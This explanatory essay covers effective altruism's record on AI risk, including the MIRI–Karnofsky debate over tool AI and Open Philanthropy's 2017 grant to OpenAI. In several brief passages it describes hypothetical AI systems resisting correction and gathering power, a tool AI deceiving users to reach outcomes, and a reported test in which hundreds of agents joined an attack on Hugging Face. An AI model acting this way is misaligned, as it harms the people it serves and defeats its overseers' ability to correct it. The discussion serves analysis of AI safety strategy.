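# Effective Altruism's Record on AI Risk: The Case That It Chose the Wrong Strategy, and the Replies

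## Effective altruism, its AI funders and five charges against its strategy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a loose set of organisations, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013), an early statement of the idea, stressed that an EA wants to do as much good as possible, and that keeping to a few decent rules about charity is not enough. Since about 2015 the movement has also supplied much of the money and many of the people for work on the dangers of advanced AI. People with widely differing views, including some of its own members, have criticised its choices in that work.

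### Origins and causes

The philosophical root of effective altruism is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their suit. The duty seems to come from weighing a small loss against a life, and the child's distance doesn't affect that comparison. Singer concluded that people who can afford luxuries ought to give some of them up to save strangers abroad.

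The argument implies that people should give but doesn't specify where. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They and some colleagues had looked for the best charities and found that good data often did not exist, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Charity raters at the time looked at things like overheads and executive pay, as a philosopher explained in a 2026 article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. GiveWell instead tried to work out what a donation achieved. It estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one, as *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, points out.

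Two years after GiveWell was founded, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. Sixty-four people joined in the first year.

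EAs choose between causes by asking how large a problem is, whether extra effort would help, and how few other people are working on it. The preference for neglected problems leads them to subjects that look odd to outsiders, since neglected problems are almost by definition unfashionable. The main causes today are global poverty and health, factory farming, and global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and AI. AI's rank among them owes much to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but adds that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development still receives much more money.

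EA has no leader or spokesperson. A 2019 estimate put the community at between 4,700 and 10,000 people, about 2,300 of them highly engaged. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found members were mostly left-leaning, male and white, with an average age of 32. Nobody can give these people orders, so "EA's strategy" is shorthand for choices that a handful of organizations made and that many individuals, though not all, then followed.

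### The bodies that made the decisions

Most of the money for AI came through Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a 2011 partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its work as funder and adviser to many donors (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Good Ventures pays for most of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. Karnofsky built up its AI programme from 2016, and by 2023 it had made about $330 million in grants for the field, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They describe it as the field's main grantmaker. A funder in that position also shapes the field through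 the proposals it rejects.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started in 2011, advises people on how to do good with their careers. Recommending a job at an AI company is also a strategic choice, and its effect grows with the number of readers who take the advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as a legal umbrella under which 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can could hire staff. Seventeen people voted on its name, which they did not intend for public use, but "effective altruism" caught on as the name of the whole movement, which CEA supports but does not direct.

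The rationalists are an online community close to EA that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blog LessWrong. Their founding interest is how to think well, while EA's is how to do good, but many people belong to both. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, which worked on the danger of AI years before any EA funder did. MIRI's staff have tended to think that making a very capable AI safe is extremely hard, and that AI will at some point improve very suddenly. The people who came to direct EA money after 2015 expected more gradual progress and an easier technical problem. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's later quarrels to that split, with reason, since planning to learn from mistakes along the way makes sense only to someone who expects gradual progress.

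### Why some people expect a catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The argument that AI poses one starts from the aim of the frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic). They want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then something more capable. Engineers train such systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may learn to pursue whatever scored well in training, even if its makers wanted something else. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to gather power and resist correction. People can catch and fix the fault as long as they are more capable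 than the system. If it becomes far more capable than they are, they might have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs, a comparison that *Effective altruism in depth* uses. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this case to a wide readership. Sceptics contest whether AI will get that capable, whether it will have goals in the relevant sense, and whether engineers will fail to correct the faults as they go.

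Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Capabilities are what the system can do, whether or not it is safe. The two are hard to separate because a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive, and they affect what a funder should support. A funder who expects AGI in forty years can pay for students and seminars, while one who expects it in five should look for people who can start work immediately.

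### The charges

Critics who think the danger is real, many of them connected to MIRI, say that EA was late and complacent. They argue that the funders expected AGI too far in the future, put the odds of disaster too low, and allocated money according to those estimates. Yudkowsky had been improvising such criticism in private without giving EAs a chance to answer, and so used *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* to ask readers to refute this account of the funders' views before any longer critique appeared.

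A separate charge is that EA helped to build the companies and the technology it feared. It rests on Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, the movement's ties to Anthropic, and research that was meant to make AI safer but also made it more capable. The blogger henryaj, who came to the movement around 2013, argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that EAs saw the importance of AI before nearly everyone else, which is how they came to hold key roles in accelerating it. He admits that all this might have happened without them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is now too close to the companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to lead the resistance.

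Another charge is that EA was too quiet and resisted a pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI until it can be made safe. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, says people around Open Philanthropy tend to be cagey and try to sound reassuringly mundane, and thinks this habit has damaged public discussion of the risk. A contributor to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, on the EA Forum, goes further and places most of the movement's money and influence with those who would race to superintelligence "safely". The usual defence is that quiet work gets results. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years on things like chip export controls and AI companies' own safety policies.

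People who care more about the older causes accuse EA of taking money and attention from better uses. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* alleges false advertising, saying the movement draws people in with global poverty and then turns them towards AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a gentler criticism from inside the movement. It reports a growing sense that, for the most prominent organisations, making AGI go well is in practice all that matters, and calls this a dangerous path.

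Finally, two camps with little else in common argue that the alarm itself did harm. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that works on the present effects of automated systems, argues that outsized attention to superintelligence undermines the governance of existing AI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Trump administration, which spent much of September 2026 attacking EA by name, argues that EA's worldview would make America fall behind China, and that the president has called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru had already joined this complaint to the one about building the technology in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), charging that EA's ideology was driving a race to proliferate harmful systems in the name of safety.

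The five charges can't all be right. If EA feared AI too little and too late, it did not also fear the same danger too much at the same time. If it should have called loudly for a pause, its alarm was not excessive. The complaint that AI took money from malaria nets also conflicts with the complaint that the AI money came too slowly. The critics disagree mostly about how dangerous advanced AI is. Those who think it very dangerous will focus on EA's lateness and silence, while those who think the danger small or imaginary will focus on diverted money and false alarm.

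Criticism from both sides does not show that EA got the balance right, since one set of critics may be correct. The charge that EA built the technology depends less than the others on which side is right, because someone who believes AI could cause extinction can make it, and so can someone like Gebru, who worries about the systems already in use. But it is in tension with the charge that EA took AI seriously too late, because if EAs had done so five years sooner, some of them might also have started building it sooner.

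### Two ways to judge a past decision

People on both sides of this dispute conflate two questions about past decisions: whether they were reasonable given what their makers knew or could have found out, and how they turned out. They usually shift to whichever question suits them.

The answers can differ. If a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and it does arrive, that alone doesn't refute the forecast. Judging it requires checking whether the evidence at the time supported 10% or something much higher. But "nobody could have known" is a poor defence if somebody objected at the time, on grounds that the decision-makers could have looked into. So it matters who warned whom, when, and with what argument.

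Judging the strategy by its results is usually hard, because EAs themselves measure results by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, they would have made most of Alice's findings anyway, and the grant achieved much less than her list of publications suggests. A funder accused of strengthening an AI company can use the same reasoning as an excuse and reply that the company would have found the money elsewhere, which nobody can test.

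EA's record is also hard to judge because the most important outcome, whether AI causes human extinction, is still unknown. If extinction never happens, nobody will be able to say with confidence which grant prevented it. Environmentalists can count species and measure carbon dioxide, but funders of AI safety rely on indirect signs, such as the quality of a company's safety research or the true intentions of its chief executive. Which signs they trust depends on the strategic views in dispute. Bensinger, despite severely criticizing EA, puts the chance that its net effect on existential risk from AI was positive at about 55%.

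### Who counts as EA

The same people have been funders, rationalists and company staff. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once shared a group house with Karnofsky, according to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Yet neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and Daniela has said, "I don't identify with that terminology."

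Whether Anthropic belongs in EA's record depends on how membership is judged. *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2020) observes that EA is both a set of philosophical commitments and a social movement, so its members have to consider which commitments a person must hold to count as one of them. Anthropic's leadership looks very EA if judged by friendships, marriages and early pledges, but it does not describe itself as EA. Self-description has become a less reliable guide since 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the movement's most famous donor, was charged with the fraud for which he later went to prison. The label became an embarrassment, and many people who once used it now say only that they work on AI safety. The definition on the movement's website is too broad to settle the question, since it includes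 anyone who is trying to find better ways to help others.

Because "EA" is used loosely, a defender can credit it with Anthropic's safety research and disown the company's part in the AI race, and a critic can do the reverse. Bensinger later apologised for conflating the views of Dario Amodei, people around Open Philanthropy and EA at large, and admitted to being unsure how to divide responsibility between Open Philanthropy, the Oxford philosophers, and MIRI and the rationalists.

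It is fairer to judge each decision separately and hold the organization that made it responsible. Open Philanthropy is responsible for its grants, 80,000 Hours for the jobs it recommended, and MIRI for its early advocacy. EA is responsible for an AI company's actions only to the extent that EA money, advice or recruits changed them, and anyone who credits EA with the benefits of that influence must also count the harm.

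## Early warnings, early doubts and the founding of the first AGI companies, 2000 to 2016

MIRI, which made the earliest decisions in this history, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to bring about smarter-than-human machines sooner. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had decided that such a machine would probably be a disaster unless its makers took extraordinary care over its goals. The Institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals fit human wishes well enough that people could safely let it become far more powerful than they are. Hardly anyone else was working on this. The Institute set out to get a Friendly AI built, by its own staff if necessary, rather than concentrate on persuading the people who build AI or slowing them down.

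### A small team with a very large task

Yudkowsky explained the plan in October 2013 at a meeting with Karnofsky, the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would recruit people who could map out the theoretical problems and find money to pay them. He said the AI could be built outside MIRI, as long as the project building it was far more worried about the problem than any that then existed. Yudkowsky saw little hope in approaching a careless AGI project thirty years later with a technique for making its system safe, because he thought safety had to be part of the design from the start.

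Steinhardt thought that researchers could add safety later in the process if they did more technical work on it. Amodei didn't see why an AI with opaque, statistical methods of perception would necessarily be dangerous. Muehlhauser granted that the fastest route to AGI was probably some "massive kluge" of machine learning, very unlike anything MIRI would design. This concession was awkward because it meant that a small group using a slow method had to finish before everyone using the fast one.

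Yudkowsky went further in a LessWrong thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, where he defined success as actually building a Friendly AI. He thought it would be dangerous for MIRI not to attempt this, because people who see their job as lecturing others rarely face the hardest problems. Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow, disagreed in the same thread. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety within fifty years, then a few hundred modestly superhuman AIs running 1,200 times faster could do it in under a month, with people checking their work. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and longtime LessWrong contributor, replied that such AIs would probably be better at making AI more capable than at making it friendly.

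Wei Dai also doubted that any small team could solve the philosophical problems. Shulman's reason for keeping the team small was that a few careful people could stop and abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. But Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* points out that philosophers have almost never agreed on a final answer to a significant problem. A Friendly AI team would have had to settle several such problems quickly.

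Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2026, after Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote that Karnofsky had spent eight years misled about the risk from AGI. Dai replied that MIRI had spent about as long planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and potentially a single philosopher. He considers this a grave strategic error and a sign that the early rationalists were less clear-headed than Ngo suggests. He added that a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for more work on that plan.

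Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully. Its first step was agent foundations, a mathematical theory of what it is to reason and pursue goals, which MIRI's researchers meant to finish before they built anything. They never finished it, so they never spent money and computing power on systems they didn't understand. Ngo thinks that if they had succeeded, the theory would also have made them much less confused about what to do next.

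This is a fair account of what happened, but it defends the plan by its outcome, and the plan was harmless because it got stuck. If the theory had worked out, a few people in a hurry would have tried to build the most powerful machine in history, and Wei Dai's doubts are about that stage. The two also disagree about whether MIRI still held to the plan in 2016. Wei Dai relies on statements from about 2013 that he can't recall MIRI clearly retracting, and on a former employee's report that MIRI was later recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He accepts that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a narrower goal, an AI that would perform one limited but drastic task to keep the world safe.

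### Karnofsky's case against the Institute

In GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and called it a shame that many people laughed at the discussion, but he didn't think the Institute was a good place to give money. He worked out his reasons in a long dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute. Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved, but conceded that nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue (GiveWell, 2011). A year later he published his full case as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

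Karnofsky argued that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He would have put the chance of catastrophe from switching it on above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the Institute's formal argument that it was safe. The argument might contain an error, as proofs in cryptography often do, or the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. He also thought that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and adjust them. Muehlhauser replied that Friendly AI was indeed very hard, but that not trying was worse. That reply holds only if there was no safer way to proceed, and Karnofsky thought there was one.

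Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", modelled on Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to a driver who can ignore it. A far more intelligent program could run the same way. Given a fixed set of data, it would calculate which action best served some aim and explain the answer to a person, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, so they could leave out the acting, and a program with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone. It might even help people work out how to build a safe agent, and so make the Institute's earlier theory redundant. It bothered Karnofsky that the Institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

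In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that tool AI sounds safe only when described in English. A program that explains things to people needs some measure of a good explanation, and the obvious measures go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A tool that aims at good results instead may tell the user something false to bring them about. Users also cannot check an answer that rests on billions of chess positions or on how a protein will fold. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone building a tool would need the same specialists as someone building an agent. He answered criticism of the Institute's silence on tool AI by noting that many eminent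 people had their own obvious solution to the problem, and that none of those solutions was tool AI.

Events have gone against Karnofsky on this point. The chatbots of the early 2020s were roughly what he had pictured, since they gave an answer and left the user to act on it. But an assistant is worth more if it can also do the work, and by late 2026 the leading models routinely worked as agents. Muehlhauser had warned of this in his reply, saying that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection and answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory as well. That is a reasonable point against the theory, but the objection to relying on tools still stands.

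Karnofsky's remaining objection, that the Institute had bet on a very specific future, was stronger. He argued that its work would matter only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence and had a distinct set of goals that someone could design in advance. He expected specialised programs to improve gradually and change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would look like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet. He also suspected that "intelligent" and "friendly" might be inseparable in practice, because programmers judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He put the chance that the Institute's distinction would end up irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%.

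Muehlhauser answered that the team wasn't committed to one design or to a sudden jump, and that its job was to become expert in the whole problem. Still, today's models came from machine learning, improved in steps, and owe little to MIRI's mathematics. Usefulness and obedience have grown together to some extent, but not always. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

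In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky criticized the Institute itself. He complained that it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, avoided tests of its competence, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, out of a budget of $541,080. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing, especially those about its past competence.

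Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone extracts money by promising a vast reward with a tiny chance of paying out, and he noted that Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. Karnofsky thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. But he advised donors who cared about it to save their money in a fund for later, because he thought withholding money from the Institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

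### The change of mind and the price of waiting

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of the cause. He summarised the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had accepted since 2007 that very powerful AI was possible and needn't share human values, but he held back because nobody with relevant-looking expertise endorsed MIRI. He assumed that such an important topic must have experts, and that if they kept quiet they must have strong counterarguments. Tool AI was his best guess at those counterarguments.

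In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked on machine learning. Many of their colleagues had no particular counterargument, but were uninterested or didn't want to look unserious. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky, who had skimmed it in advance and found its message very similar to MIRI's but clearer, expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. The critics' arguments didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none of the researchers he saw raised the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 led him to give up what was left of his old view. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success, and which seemed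 to make agents easier to build than tools. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

Karnofsky asked himself whether he should have, and easily could have, changed his mind sooner. He didn't think so, because he had understood the arguments and discussed them at length with their defenders, though he acknowledged that others had educated themselves better in the same time. He was a little easy on himself. MIRI's basic argument hardly changed between 2012 and 2015, but his picture of what AI researchers believed did, and he could have learned what they believed by asking more of them in 2012. He had tried the tool idea on friends in technical fields and took it as support that they often found it intuitive. His criticisms of MIRI as an organisation hold up better, because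 he could check those facts himself and its director accepted many of them.

It is hard to estimate how much the delay mattered, partly because "eight years" overstates it. GiveWell didn't look at speculative causes until 2011, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015, so the money came perhaps four years later than it might have. Small sums would have made a large difference in those years. Muehlhauser thought that a Friendly AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year, several times the Institute's whole budget in 2009. But money given then would have gone into the plan that Wei Dai criticises. A better use would have been to pay university researchers to work on AI safety while machine learning was still a small field and before Google bought DeepMind. It is doubtful that a funder could have found enough willing researchers in 2012, since few took the subject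 seriously.

Yudkowsky has since called it "a huge, huge mistake" not to spend more on alignment while it was small, weird and unproven, and says no later money could repair the damage. He didn't specify whose mistake it was, or in which years. Ngo mostly blames Karnofsky for what he did after changing his mind. In Ngo's view, Karnofsky had misjudged the issue because MIRI lacked prestige, and then went on to fund prestigious institutions. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, about a tenth of what Russell's new centre at Berkeley received at around the same time. Karnofsky had just written that MIRI's staff were among the few people who had thought hard about the problem, so expertise alone doesn't easily explain the gap, though his doubts about MIRI's plan explain some of it.

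### How the warnings reached the builders

While Karnofsky waited for experts to take AGI seriously, a few of them had already started a company to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, sought funding in 2010. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed Thiel.

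The introduction is well documented, but how much it mattered is less certain. Mallaby thinks Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot, because Thiel had known him for years and had never heard him recommend a company. But he also reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, was the driving force behind the firm's first investment in DeepMind. Nobody has shown that DeepMind would have failed to raise the money elsewhere.

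There is even less evidence that the danger of AI attracted Thiel. A *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong says he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to put in more. Karnofsky, who had watched him speak at Singularity Summits, thought in 2012 that Thiel wanted faster innovation and might support the Institute because it stirred up interest in ambitious technology. If so, the Institute helped DeepMind through its contacts, and its warnings had little to do with Thiel's investment. That still counts against the Institute by its own standards, since it gave a careful company and a careless one the same kind of help, a meeting with an investor who wasn't especially worried about the danger. DeepMind stayed short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

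The warnings had a clearer influence on OpenAI, founded the following year. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was already worried, and that year he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Documents from his later lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that the rivalry lasted. In notes of a 2017 conversation, Greg Brockman, another founder, talks of a time when the "enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind.

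These papers show that the founders talked about the danger and used it as a reason to build AGI themselves, but they don't establish that fear was the motive. Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whom he hoped to recruit, so he had good reason to bring up the danger whether or not it worried him. Ngo once attributed the founding of OpenAI to Silicon Valley's habit of acting quickly and now attributes it to a desire for power, but he was not present when it was founded.

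The founders didn't do what the people who raised the alarm had recommended. OpenAI promised to share its work openly, which Ngo calls close to the opposite of what early rationalists wanted. Hassabis objected to this and pointed Musk to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. EA's funders had little to do with any of this, since Open Philanthropy didn't make its first AI grant until 2015 or fund OpenAI until 2017. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the organisers of conferences like the one in Puerto Rico were the people who had spread the warning.

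### Does alarm about AI speed AI up?

The economist Tyler Cowen made the general claim in April 2023, when he called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He quoted a comment by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help to run LessWrong, that the movement had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had probably brought AGI closer. Habryka and Pace regretted this, though they were unsure of it. Cowen, who is much happier about AI, took it as proof of the movement's influence. He added that voters and politicians expect the security establishment to handle threats to national survival, so talk of doomsday would put the military and intelligence agencies in charge of AI.

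The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), but he blames the people who warned that AGI was imminent. He thinks they gave the AI companies free publicity, made them rich on a promise the companies hadn't kept, and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He suspects that this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

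Both versions have a plausible mechanism. A warning about AI contains two claims, that the technology will be enormously powerful and that its makers may lose control of it. A listener can believe the first and dismiss the second, which fits the Trump administration, since it worries about China and not about an AI takeover. A listener can also believe both and conclude that he had better be the one to build it, which fits Altman's email.

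But there is less evidence that the warnings sped up AI beyond their role in OpenAI's founding. Neither Cowen nor Marcus names an investor who put in money because of a warning, and by 2026 investors had more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of that year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Cowen's prediction about the security establishment has come partly true, though its officials have sometimes slowed AI down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Even without the warnings, Google would have had the computers, the researchers and a reason to build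 AI. The warnings probably led to OpenAI being founded sooner, or in a different form, but nobody knows how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result.

Marcus also says that the forecasts of near AGI were badly wrong. As support, he reprints a list of AI's failings from the summer of 2025, when he thought it laughable to expect developers to fix them all within two or three years. Much of that list is now out of date. He wrote then that he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. Marcus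 was also hard-pressed to find any domain where models worked without constant human help. But in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in eleven days, with one engineer supervising the AI.

He was right that the last stretch is hard. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, but California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. So the public models aren't AGI yet. But the two-to-three-year forecast that Marcus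 ridiculed doesn't run out until between the summers of 2027 and 2028, and someone who made it in 2025 has more reason for confidence now than then.

The criticism of the warnings depends on how close AGI is. If it is not near, as Marcus believes, the warnings were false advertising that enriched a few companies. If it is near, the warnings were true, but some people who heard them used them as a reason to start building it.

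## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

In March 2017, within a year of explaining his change of mind, Karnofsky committed Open Philanthropy to giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was then a nonprofit about fifteen months old, and most of its work went into making AI more capable.

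Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and that it proposed general support and a partnership instead. So Open Philanthropy could probably have funded safety work alone, but it preferred the broader grant.

### What Open Philanthropy expected to get

Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to form a partnership with OpenAI. It wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did), did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. It expected such organisations to make safety research respectable, to give people somewhere to do it, and to shape policy if powerful AI came soon. It also expected to learn about the field and meet influential people in it by working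 with one of them.

Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI got $3.75 million over three years that October, an eighth of what OpenAI got. Open Philanthropy explained that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. It also thought that nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away, so it seemed better to be present when decisions were made than to fund a particular line of research.

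Open Philanthropy's forecast of OpenAI's importance was excellent, but its judgement of OpenAI's leaders, whom it called "highly value-aligned with us", looks worse. It had disagreed with their early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely, but took their later statements as a sign that the disagreement was over.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed some unusually close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. It also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. Disclosing the ties was honest, but the grant still depended on whether OpenAI's leaders would listen to someone worried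 about safety, and friends and housemates are poorly placed to judge that about each other.

### Ben Hoffman's objections

That spring, Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger and former housemate of Christiano's, attacked the whole project in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017). If OpenAI's research was a real step towards superintelligence, he argued, a second strong competitor would take away the lead that might have let DeepMind stop and check its work, and publishing the results would help others who cared less about safety. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, recruits and attention, including Karnofsky's own time, away from groups like MIRI that were, in his view, working on the actual problem.

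Hoffman wrongly thought the second possibility more likely, but his argument also covered the actual outcome, in which OpenAI ended DeepMind's lead. He was mainly arguing against founding OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy hadn't done. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that a race already under way would go better with someone worried about AI risk on one of the boards.

Hoffman's second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), replied to people who had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that in a year, people deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI and MIRI on the same list of grants and assume that the experts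 agreed about both.

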